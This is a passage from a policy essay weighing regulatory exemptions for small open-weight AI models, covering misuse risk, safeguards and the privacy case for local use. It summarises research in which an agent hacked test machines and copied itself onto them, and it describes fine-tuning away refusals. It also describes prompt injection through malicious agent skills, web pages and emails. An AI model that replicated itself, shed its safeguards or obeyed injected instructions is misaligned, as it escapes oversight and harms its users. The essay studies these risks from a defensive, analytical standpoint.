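Opponents of any exemption for open models can also point out that developers choose to give up control. A company that expects its model to fail a safety test could publish the weights and say it no longer controls them. The White House's voluntary framework already works a little like this, since it asks to test leading closed models but not open ones. Slater links to an earlier Tech Policy Press article that calls for "no exemptions" for what it terms unsecured open-source AI. He thinks this view mistakes openness for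 a lack of safety, because open developers can test and document their work like anyone else, and because many harms depend on where and how people use a model.

Both sides have a point, but they are largely talking about different stages. Before release, a developer fully controls the weights and knows more about them than anyone else. Slater's own principle therefore supports a duty to test a potentially dangerous open-weight model thoroughly before release, and openness does not reduce that duty. The same principle rules out a duty to monitor strangers after release, but the developer can still do some things, such as warning users and hosting sites about a fault and reporting incidents it hears about.

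Applying the same tests to open and closed models would still burden open developers more. If a test finds that a model without safeguards can help a novice with a dangerous task, a closed developer can release it with filters and watch for people who get around them. An open-weight developer has to remove the ability from the weights in a way that survives fine-tuning, or not publish them. This disadvantage reflects a real difference in risk.

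A developer could also avoid a duty based on knowledge by never testing its model, and so never learning of any problems. The law would therefore have to base the duty on what a developer should have known. That standard would require very little of a student who fine-tuned a 7B model to summarise lecture notes, but a great deal of a company that trained a 32B model on a library of virology papers.

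### Models from abroad

All these rules work best when the legislature can enforce them against the developer, but the 32B models in this section's examples come from China. In July 2026, Masnick, a critic of such restrictions who writes for the blog Techdirt, reported that the Trump administration had considered limiting open-weight models, amid talk of keeping Chinese AI out of the United States. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. Slater says that more than 250 organisations signed it besides Nvidia and Microsoft, and that they asked for targeted measures against genuine risks. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said it opposed a ban.

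The Republican chairs of two House committees returned to the subject on 20 November. Their report calls American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models as an alternative.

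Those measures are aimed at organisations, which have contracts and auditors, and would barely affect a person who had already downloaded Qwen3-32B. An American exemption for small models would make little difference to that person either, since Alibaba publishes its weights from China whether or not Congress exempts them. The exemption would mainly let American developers compete with Alibaba on equal terms. If Congress put heavy duties on small models and couldn't enforce them abroad, the duties would fall on American developers, while home users would switch to foreign models that nobody in the United States had tested.

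The EU has a similar difficulty, partly because of its own open-source exemption. It normally requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. The exemption removes that duty for open-source models without systemic risk, which include most of the Chinese models that people run at home.

That leaves hosting sites as the most practical place to act. If sites could distribute a small model only after it had passed a basic test, whoever made it, a foreign developer that wanted American users would have some reason to cooperate. People could still download untested models from sites abroad, so the rule would reduce their use without ending it.

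## What harm a small local model can do

Testing small models at hosting sites is worthwhile only if some of them could do serious damage. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, a research organisation, estimates how much computing power a person would need to run a fraud or propaganda campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri finds that nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware, and argues that rules written for large models miss them.

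### The hardware behind a scam or a botnet

Puri first collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, equivalent to a drop from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion. The data seem to date from about May 2025, when the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% was a modest score. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

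The study then reconstructs four kinds of campaign from real cases. Two are the 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million and a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit in two weeks. The other two are voice-cloning scams and the mass production of fake nude images. Puri measured how much work text, image and audio models did on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and multiplied that by the size of each campaign. The simulations varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post, and Puri widened the resulting range tenfold in each direction.

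Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri says they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. By Nvidia's specifications, five RTX 5090 gaming cards would match them in speed and memory bandwidth.

These figures measure what it takes to produce the material and are little help in judging whether a campaign would succeed. Puri assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough and admits that this isn't fully proven. The email simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the company's email accounts. At 50 tokens per second, one gaming card could write all 65,000 tweets in just over a day, but someone would still have to create 13,000 accounts and keep the platform from closing them. The people behind the original botnet managed without a language model, so writing the text probably wasn't the main difficulty.

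Puri also asks whether regulators could lower their compute limits, and compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI. According to the paper, every ordinary use needs more computation than any of the campaigns, but its own figures don't support that. The table adds an estimate for the botnet, based on Puri's ranges for the number of posts, their length and the size of the model.

| Workload | Trillions of operations |
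|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Writing the botnet's posts | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine | 1 million to 10 million |

(The email figure is probably too low. A thousand employees who each get 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens, but the paper counts 800,000.)

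Puri's conclusion still holds after the correction. Some harmless workloads need more computing power than the botnet and others need less, so a limit low enough to stop the botnet would also stop biologists from predicting protein structures. Most of these figures are for running models, so they are stronger evidence against hardware limits than against the training thresholds in the EU and American laws. Those thresholds don't help here either, since Puri notes that every model in the study falls below the EU's 10^25.

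### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Very small models are already good enough for some kinds of deception. Puri cites a study in which 7B open models were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. In another study, people identified fake faces from a model with under 1 billion parameters only about 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. People did about as badly with synthetic speech, some of it from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, also used a lightweight model. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies stayed online after the original code was taken down.

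A size limit low enough to put a voice model with 10 million parameters under oversight would do the same to practically every existing language model. So almost no model would qualify for an exemption that required it to be useless for fraud.

The frontier laws target single catastrophic incidents rather than everyday harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Everyday harm can be larger in total. Puri cites FBI figures showing that business email fraud cost $2.9 billion in 2023, but doesn't estimate how much of that involved AI. However, those losses came from many separate frauds, most of which would have been possible without any particular model.

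An exemption from frontier duties should therefore depend on whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. A safety framework does little about phishing, because an email asking for an urgent payment looks the same whether the sender is honest or not. Puri makes a similar point about phone scams, whose scripts can closely resemble ordinary telemarketing. Laws against fraud and blackmail already apply, whatever software the offender uses. The objection is that everyday harms are the ones happening now, and an exemption might look like permission to ignore them. Legislators can answer this objection by keeping the exemption narrow. A law could exempt small general-purpose models from frontier duties and still ban tools of any size that are built to undress people in photographs.

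### How well small models can hack

Hacking can cause either kind of harm, since a hacker might empty one bank account or shut down a hospital network.

The evidence of danger is weakest for the smallest models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models in under 6 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. The tasks came from picoCTF, a competition designed for high-school students, where players search for a hidden piece of text. The better model solved about a quarter of the puzzles on its first attempt. Adding a second copy of the model to plan and delegate raised that to 39%, and letting the model try five times raised it to 41%. Nordio and Lotto conclude that better software around a small model lowers the barrier for attackers. That seems right, but the model still solved fewer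 than half of these beginners' puzzles with either method.

Models that fill a gaming card's memory do much better at some parts of the job. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing one of those flaws and showed it to eight cheaper models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. All eight found the flaw. Their results differed on a subtler flaw, which gpt-oss-120b explained fully, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust. The models were also bad at recognising safe code. When Fort showed them the first piece of code with its flaw repaired, gpt-oss-20b reported a vulnerability in all three runs.

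*Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* objects that the small models were told where to look, whereas Mythos had to search. Fort says much the same, and adds that the tests don't show open models carrying out an attack from start to finish. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that works with many models, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the system. AISLE later answered the objection about searching in *System Over Model*, which reports that a simple program scanning code with a model of 3.6 billion active parameters repeatedly found the first flaw. An attacker would still lose time to false alarms, but needs only one real flaw.

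The most worrying result for models small enough to run at home comes from Palisade Research. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into vulnerable test machines, steal login details and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, as often as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4, a frontier model from a year earlier, succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 never did. A larger Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in only 6 to 19%, so ranking the two Qwen models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

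The researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B on one data-centre chip, but at 4 bits per weight it takes about 14 GB and fits on a gaming card. The copy needs similar hardware on its new machine, and most office computers don't have it. Each target had one of four known types of vulnerability, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended company. Still, the model completed the whole sequence without a person choosing the steps, something none of the puzzle tests required.

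Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking puzzles to test whether training a model specifically to hack makes it much more dangerous (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, it failed every time unless it had hints. Most failures came from general problems such as wasting time or giving up too soon. Small models have since become much better agents, so this August 2025 result is probably a poor guide to what the same training would do now.

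Much larger open models show what may reach home computers next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model kept pace with one of Anthropic's best models until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If home models trail the best models by about a year in hacking too, they would reach that level sometime in 2027. However, the simulated networks had no one defending them, and nobody has shown that the one-year lag holds for long attacks.

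### Biological advice from a general-purpose model

For biology, Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with more than $1 million to spend on computing. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology problems. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on those questions, but it still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

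The trained gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says its safety advisers reached the same conclusion about the trained model.

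That reassuring result covers one model in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. By April 2026 the best card-sized models scored about eight points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index than gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models. Written tests may also become more relevant as laboratories automate. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) cited a benchmark on which the top language models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic lab equipment.

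Size does matter among models of the same generation. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They estimated dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of requests. Multiplying the two gives a score of 7%. If training raises its compliance to 95%, the score rises to about 67%. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards made more difference in larger models, which knew more. The measure overstates what the smallest models can do, since one that guesses on four-option questions and always complies would score 25%. Still, the pattern is the best evidence for an exemption based on size, at least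 when the law is passed, but it doesn't show that a 32B model of 2027 will know less than a 405B model of 2024.

### Small models built for biology

Parameter count is least useful for models trained on biological data. These models learn from DNA, proteins or images of cells, and researchers use them to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Pannu treats them as a separate class from language models. *ViroBench* (2026) compared 66 models of genetic sequences on tasks involving viruses and found that the variety of species in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. A small model trained on that principle scored 67.5% higher than much larger ones.

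President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Nothing equivalent has replaced it, according to *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon project that mapped 18 American and British policies. The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't apply to a model that can only read and write DNA.

The old line, at 10^23 training operations, would have covered the more capable models in the Evo family of genome models. By the usual rule of thumb, the original 7B Evo took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations to train, well below the line. The 7B version of its successor, Evo 2, had about eight times as much training data and falls almost exactly on the line. The largest Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24, which is above the old line but only about a fiftieth of the threshold in the state laws. However, ViroBench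 suggests that a smaller model with better-chosen data could stay below the old line and still do well.

A rule could instead be based on training data, for example by requiring extra review of any model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people. As with a rule based on compute, the developer would know before training began whether it applied. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, covers both data controls and numerical thresholds for extra review. A data rule would also apply to harmless models, such as one that tracks flu variants for a health agency, so it should lead to a review rather than a ban.

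### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

One more 8B chatbot adds almost no phishing risk, because criminals can already download dozens like it and blocking a new one wouldn't remove those.

Wallace and colleagues applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss-120b. On most of their biology tests, another open model already scored about as well, so they concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little. They had trained only their own model for the worst case, so the comparison probably overstated its relative danger.

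But the comparison leaves out who can run each model. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2, two of the three open models they compared with gpt-oss-120b, need a server, while gpt-oss-120b can run on a well-equipped desktop. Someone who wanted dangerous advice without a hosting company seeing the questions would have gained more from gpt-oss-120b than the scores suggest. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Many more people could misuse a small model with the same abilities, so a small model can have a higher marginal risk than a large one that scores no better.

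The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can also add up to a substantial one. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider absolute risk too. A legislature could fix the baseline at a certain date, so that a developer couldn't justify a dangerous model by pointing to last month's slightly less dangerous one. The argument against a fixed baseline is that last month's model is still available, so blocking the new one achieves little. This is convincing for models that copy existing abilities, but much weaker for a specialised biology model that can do something no public model could do before, because there is no earlier model to compare it with and all of its risk is marginal.

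### Can defences elsewhere do the work?

Sceptics of regulating small models argue that a model's output is only one step towards harm, and that society can block later steps. In biology, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone has to physically make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. Companies that sell custom DNA can screen orders and customers, which protects people whichever model the buyer used. In computer security, agencies of the Five Eyes alliance have urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that governments no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals.

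The reply is that when a model runs locally, no provider can spot misuse early or close an account. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace misuse to its source afterwards. Their view carries some weight because some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models.

When a model runs locally, no AI provider can watch for misuse. How much that matters depends on whether anyone else could detect the crime. A botnet has to post on a platform and a phishing email has to pass through a mail service. Those companies can detect patterns and close accounts, so the AI provider is only one check among several. A person planning a biological attack might need no one's help until they order materials. Before then, their questions to a chatbot could be the only warning, and no provider would see them if the model ran locally.

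The Congressional Research Service reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is concerned that DNA screening may also miss some AI-designed sequences. Puri adds that designing a pathogen could be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine against it.

The sceptics therefore have a good case on fraud and propaganda, and a fairly good one on hacking, where defenders can use the same tools. Their case is weakest on biology, because DNA screening isn't yet reliable enough to justify exempting a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Screening is worth improving whether or not small models are exempted.

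### Safeguards that stay in the weights

If nobody can supervise a local model, any protection has to be built into the model file. Refusals offer little protection because users can easily train them away. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues includes a method that needs no training, and Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all refusals without hurting performance on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data also sometimes weakens its refusals unintentionally. Researchers have designed refusals meant to survive tampering, but Dombrowski and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to the training settings can defeat them.

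Filtering the training data is instead meant to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the best result so far, from removing text about hazardous biology before training. The models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge. For a 7B model, that much training costs about $18 at the rental price used earlier. An attacker would find it harder to collect enough relevant text, about as much as a couple of thousand books contain.

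OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology sources, but the model did about as well on biology as one trained without that reduction. Partial filtering may leave enough information for a model to work out the rest.

The other result concerns Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7B version on some of the missing viruses. In under an hour on one H100, it learned to predict the sequences of a closely related species that they had held back. Predicting more distant relatives was much harder, and in one case 2,000 steps of training brought no significant improvement. After about 29 hours of training, the model's predictions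 of how mutations affect viruses had a correlation of 0.16 with laboratory results, up from 0.03. That correlation is still weak, and predicting the effects of mutations is far from designing a working virus. But an attacker can download the missing sequences from public databases, so filtering protects a genome model less than a language model whose missing knowledge is scattered across thousands of documents.

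Filtering also removes only the knowledge stored in a language model. A user can still supply the missing information by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. It is hard to see how filtering could remove hacking ability without damaging ordinary programming ability, because both depend on understanding how software fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how effective any of these safeguards will be.

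A legislature could still limit the exemption to models whose training data was carefully filtered for biology. The duty to filter would fall on the company that trains the original model, because nobody who later receives the model can reliably remove the knowledge. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a filtered model would get the protection without extra work or expense. Legitimate virologists who want to work offline would lose most, and they would need some way to get an unfiltered model.

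## The privacy case for running a model at home

A local model has no provider to watch for misuse or keep a record of what its user asked.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent partner. Encryption protects the question on its way to OpenAI's servers, but the servers have to decrypt it because the model needs the text. OpenAI then keeps the conversation in the user's account. Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, says that when a user deletes a chat, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Users can choose whether OpenAI may use their chats to improve ChatGPT. As long as the company holds the text, employees with the right access can read it, hackers can steal it, and police or people suing the company can ask a court for it.

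A local model can answer the same question without any text leaving the computer. The software may still save the conversation to disk, and police with a warrant can seize the computer, but its owner would normally learn of the warrant and could contest it. Local use isn't safer for everyone. Someone with a violent partner might be better off with a cloud account and a good password, because the partner is much more likely to look through a shared laptop than to obtain records from OpenAI.

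Conversations this sensitive are a small share of a very large total. OpenAI and academic economists classified ChatGPT messages in 2025 and found that about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* now puts weekly users at over a billion, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

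### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI didn't tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Anyone who deleted a chat in those three weeks had no reason to suspect OpenAI would keep it.

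OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. But Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved under the order stayed accessible. In October 2025 Lightcap wrote that OpenAI would keep some data from April to September because the newspaper was still demanding it, and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

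The newspaper also wanted the logs. OpenAI says it first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. By July the plaintiffs were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected that proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

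Wang's reasoning matters to people who have never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper. According to the National Law Review, she considered even logs that reproduce no articles relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' work. The court called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought they were protected well enough by the limited sample, the removal of personal details, and an order restricting the plaintiffs' use of the logs.

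Wang then called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them, removing less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

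The first sample came from tens of billions of logs. If the total was 20 billion and OpenAI picked logs at random, each log had a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen. A person with 1,000 logs would have had a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

The plaintiffs' lawyers get text without names, so they won't necessarily know whose secrets they are reading. OpenAI also had its own reasons for resisting, since the logs might help the other side. But an unusual story can identify someone without a name, and the users weren't parties to the case.

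The litigation also gives providers a reason to delete less. In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company that fears such an accusation may keep more than its privacy policy suggests. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that in early November the court still hadn't ruled on the main question of whether the training was lawful. Other providers are affected too. OpenAI says Anthropic agreed to produce 5 million of its users' conversations in another case.

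### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI talk to invented characters, including ones that pose as therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors.

Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the chats cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each one is linked to a profile and an IP address, and sometimes to a risk score the company gave the user. Character.AI's privacy policy had said that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under the proposed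 terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow that policy or delete data on request, and could sell the data again. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal also depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users.

The objections had some effect. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that, at the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. The lead bidder, a company formed a day before Character.AI picked it, had to reveal who was behind it. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

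That bidder won the auction by offering over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. It also says that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. Adults' data will move with the platform if the court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. The announcement promises high privacy standards but doesn't mention any duty to honour deletion requests.

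This case supports local use better than the ChatGPT case does. A court can supervise lawyers who read a sample of logs, but once a new owner has full chats linked to users, those users depend on the owner's promises. A developer of a local model could go bankrupt without having any chats to sell.

### Buterin's laptop

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Vitalik Buterin describes the system he built to avoid depending on cloud AI. He fears that "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" will undo recent progress on privacy.

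Buterin runs Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B. On a laptop with the mobile version of Nvidia's 5090, which has 24 GB of memory, it produces 90 tokens a second, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters. Two machines with 128 GB of memory ran it at 51 and 60 tokens a second. They could also run a 122B model, but only at 18 and 22. Buterin finds anything below 50 too annoying to be worth using, so the extra memory didn't get him a better model.

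The model works as an agent that can read Buterin's email and his messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. It does this through a small program he wrote, which also lets it send messages to Buterin himself. Before it can send a message to anyone else, a window shows him the message and he has to approve it. He added this step because an incoming email could contain instructions that take over the model and make it send scams to his contacts or give away his data.

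He tested the approval window with a scam email. The model refused the first time, and the second time it responded with advice to reconsider. He doesn't rely on this, since a cleverer attack might get past the model, but he hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that requiring both to agree catches more of them. He would do the same for a cryptocurrency wallet, perhaps letting the agent spend up to $100 a day without asking.

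Buterin also runs the agent inside a sandbox, where it can access only one folder and any other files he has approved. He keeps a local copy of Wikipedia, so some questions don't need a web search.

### What still gets out

Web searches are the most obvious way a local agent leaks private information. If it searches for women's shelters in a particular town, the search engine gets roughly the same information ChatGPT would have. Wikipedia can't replace that search because it doesn't list which shelters have room. Buterin wanted a search tool that hides where a request came from by sending it through Tor, an anonymity network, but he hadn't built one.

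Add-ons can be worse because they may steal data on purpose. Many agents use "skills", text files that explain how to do a task, often with programs attached. Buterin quotes security researchers who examined skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of them. One skill silently sent data to its author's server. If every skill a user might pick had a 15% chance of being malicious, someone who installed five would have a 56% chance of installing at least one malicious one. An agent can also be hijacked without any add-on. When researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer asked their agent to summarise some web pages, one page contained instructions to download and run a program.

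Approving messages doesn't close all of these routes. An agent that can both read private email and search the web could put a secret into a search query without writing to anyone. Buterin suggests a stricter version in which only processes without internet access can see private messages. That would work, but the agent then couldn't look up train times for a trip a friend proposed by email.

A weaker model can fail at hard tasks and get simple facts wrong. Buterin's local model made a simple flashcard app at the first attempt but couldn't write a difficult piece of cryptographic code, so he gave that problem to Claude, a cloud model. His local model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when it is 2,768 km. A similar mistake in a medical answer could do more harm than a leaked question.

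Local models also take work to set up. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, favours them because they give people more control and let them see how the model is used. But he notes that users must choose a model, a level of quantisation and the software to run it, while a cloud service offers a simple chat window. He also hopes people will fine-tune models on their own writing and preferences, which would make the model file private and worth stealing. Buterin warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure. Someone who carelessly installs an agent with full access to their email may well end up with less privacy than a ChatGPT user.

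### Getting privacy without running the model

Some cloud services can offer much of the same protection. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes a question and stores neither the question nor the answer. The preservation order in the New York Times litigation didn't apply to OpenAI's zero-retention customers or to the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT. It did apply to individuals, including those who paid for Plus or Pro. OpenAI describes zero retention as an option for business customers, so an individual can't simply switch it on.

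Confidential computing protects the user's question with hardware rather than relying on the provider's promise. The user's software sends the encrypted question to a protected part of the provider's chip, which decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Before sending anything, the software checks a signed statement from the chip identifying the exact program it is running, so a version that secretly kept logs would fail the check. Buterin says people break this kind of hardware "all the time", but that it still greatly reduces leaks if the user's software actually checks the statement. A stronger method, fully homomorphic encryption, computes on data without decrypting it. He considers it too slow for now, since any model small enough to run that way would also run at home.

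Sam Altman has called for "AI privilege", which would protect chats roughly as the law protects what a client tells a lawyer. Such a privilege would have given ChatGPT users a much stronger argument against handing over the logs. But because privilege only limits what a court can demand, it wouldn't stop a company from storing chats, selling them or losing them to hackers.

| Option | Can the provider read the question? | Can a court get it from the provider? | Main weakness |
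|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud chat | Yes | Yes | The provider may have to keep deleted chats |
| Zero retention | Yes, while answering | Not afterwards | The user has to trust the provider |
| Confidential computing | No, if the hardware is secure | Only in encrypted form | Attackers sometimes break the hardware |
| Legal privilege | Yes | Usually not | It doesn't prevent theft or sale |
| Local model | There is no provider | No, but it can ask the user | Searches and add-ons leak, and answers are worse |

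These options also differ in how well they protect against misuse. A provider that stores nothing can still run a filter on each question as it arrives. With confidential computing, the filter can run inside the protected hardware, so it can refuse a request for help with a nerve agent without any employee reading the request. Users also can't retrain a hosted model to remove its refusals, as they could with a model at home. However, the provider can no longer review weeks of an account's activity. For the most dangerous models, hosting them this way seems a better compromise between privacy and safety than publishing the weights.

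### Some model or any model

The privacy argument is strong enough to support a right to run some useful model at home. Buterin finds that even modest laptops handle transcription, summaries, translation and grammar checking well, and those tasks often involve medical letters, contracts or recordings of meetings. A small model can also protect someone who uses a large one by stripping names and other private details from a question before passing it to the cloud, which Buterin would like local models to do by default.

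Privacy is a much weaker reason for a right to run any model, however capable. A person who wants to discuss their marriage in private needs a competent model, but not one that can help a novice make a pathogen. Some people, such as virologists, need the dangerous ability for confidential work, but they could get access through a licence or a confidential cloud service.

Supporters of a broader right can reply that a model that seems competent today may seem hopeless in three years. If the law held local models at their 2026 level while cloud models kept improving, people would send more of their private business to the cloud, as Buterin did with his code. That is a good argument for reviewing the limit regularly, but it doesn't show that every new ability must be available at home, since most private tasks have nothing to do with weapons.

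Stronger duties on cloud providers would protect far more people than local models would, because most users will never set one up. Legislators could require providers to offer individuals zero retention and to tell users promptly when a court orders the provider to keep deleted chats. They could also make privacy promises binding on whoever buys a bankrupt company. These duties would be worth having whether or not small models were exempt from oversight. But the duties depend on companies complying and regulators noticing when companies don't, while a local model with no internet connection protects its user even if both fail.

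### Oversight that never sees a prompt

Users' privacy is a weak reason to exempt developers from oversight. A developer can calculate its training compute, filter its data and test the model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it. A regulator can examine all of that without learning anything about the people who later run the model.

Hosting sites can also check models without seeing anyone's prompts. A site that tests a model file when someone uploads it doesn't need to know who downloads it. If a law made sites check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, they would have a list of who downloaded which one. The list wouldn't contain anyone's prompts, but it would still reveal sensitive facts, such as who had downloaded a model advertised for sexual role-play or for coping with addiction. Legislators can avoid this by requiring sites to test the files without identifying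 the people who download them.

A duty to monitor how people use a model requires a person or software to examine their questions. Cloud providers can do that, though courts can demand the logs they keep for it. Monitoring a local model this way would require software on the user's own computer that reports back, which would remove most of the reason for running the model at home.

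## The freedom case, and what enforcement against individuals would take

Someone who never types anything private into a model might still object to a law against running one at home. They might fear that a few companies will control a powerful technology, or think that the law should punish harmful acts rather than restrict tools. They might believe they have a legal right to own or publish a model. Or they might doubt that a government could enforce such a law without searching people's computers.

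### A hedge against a few central servers

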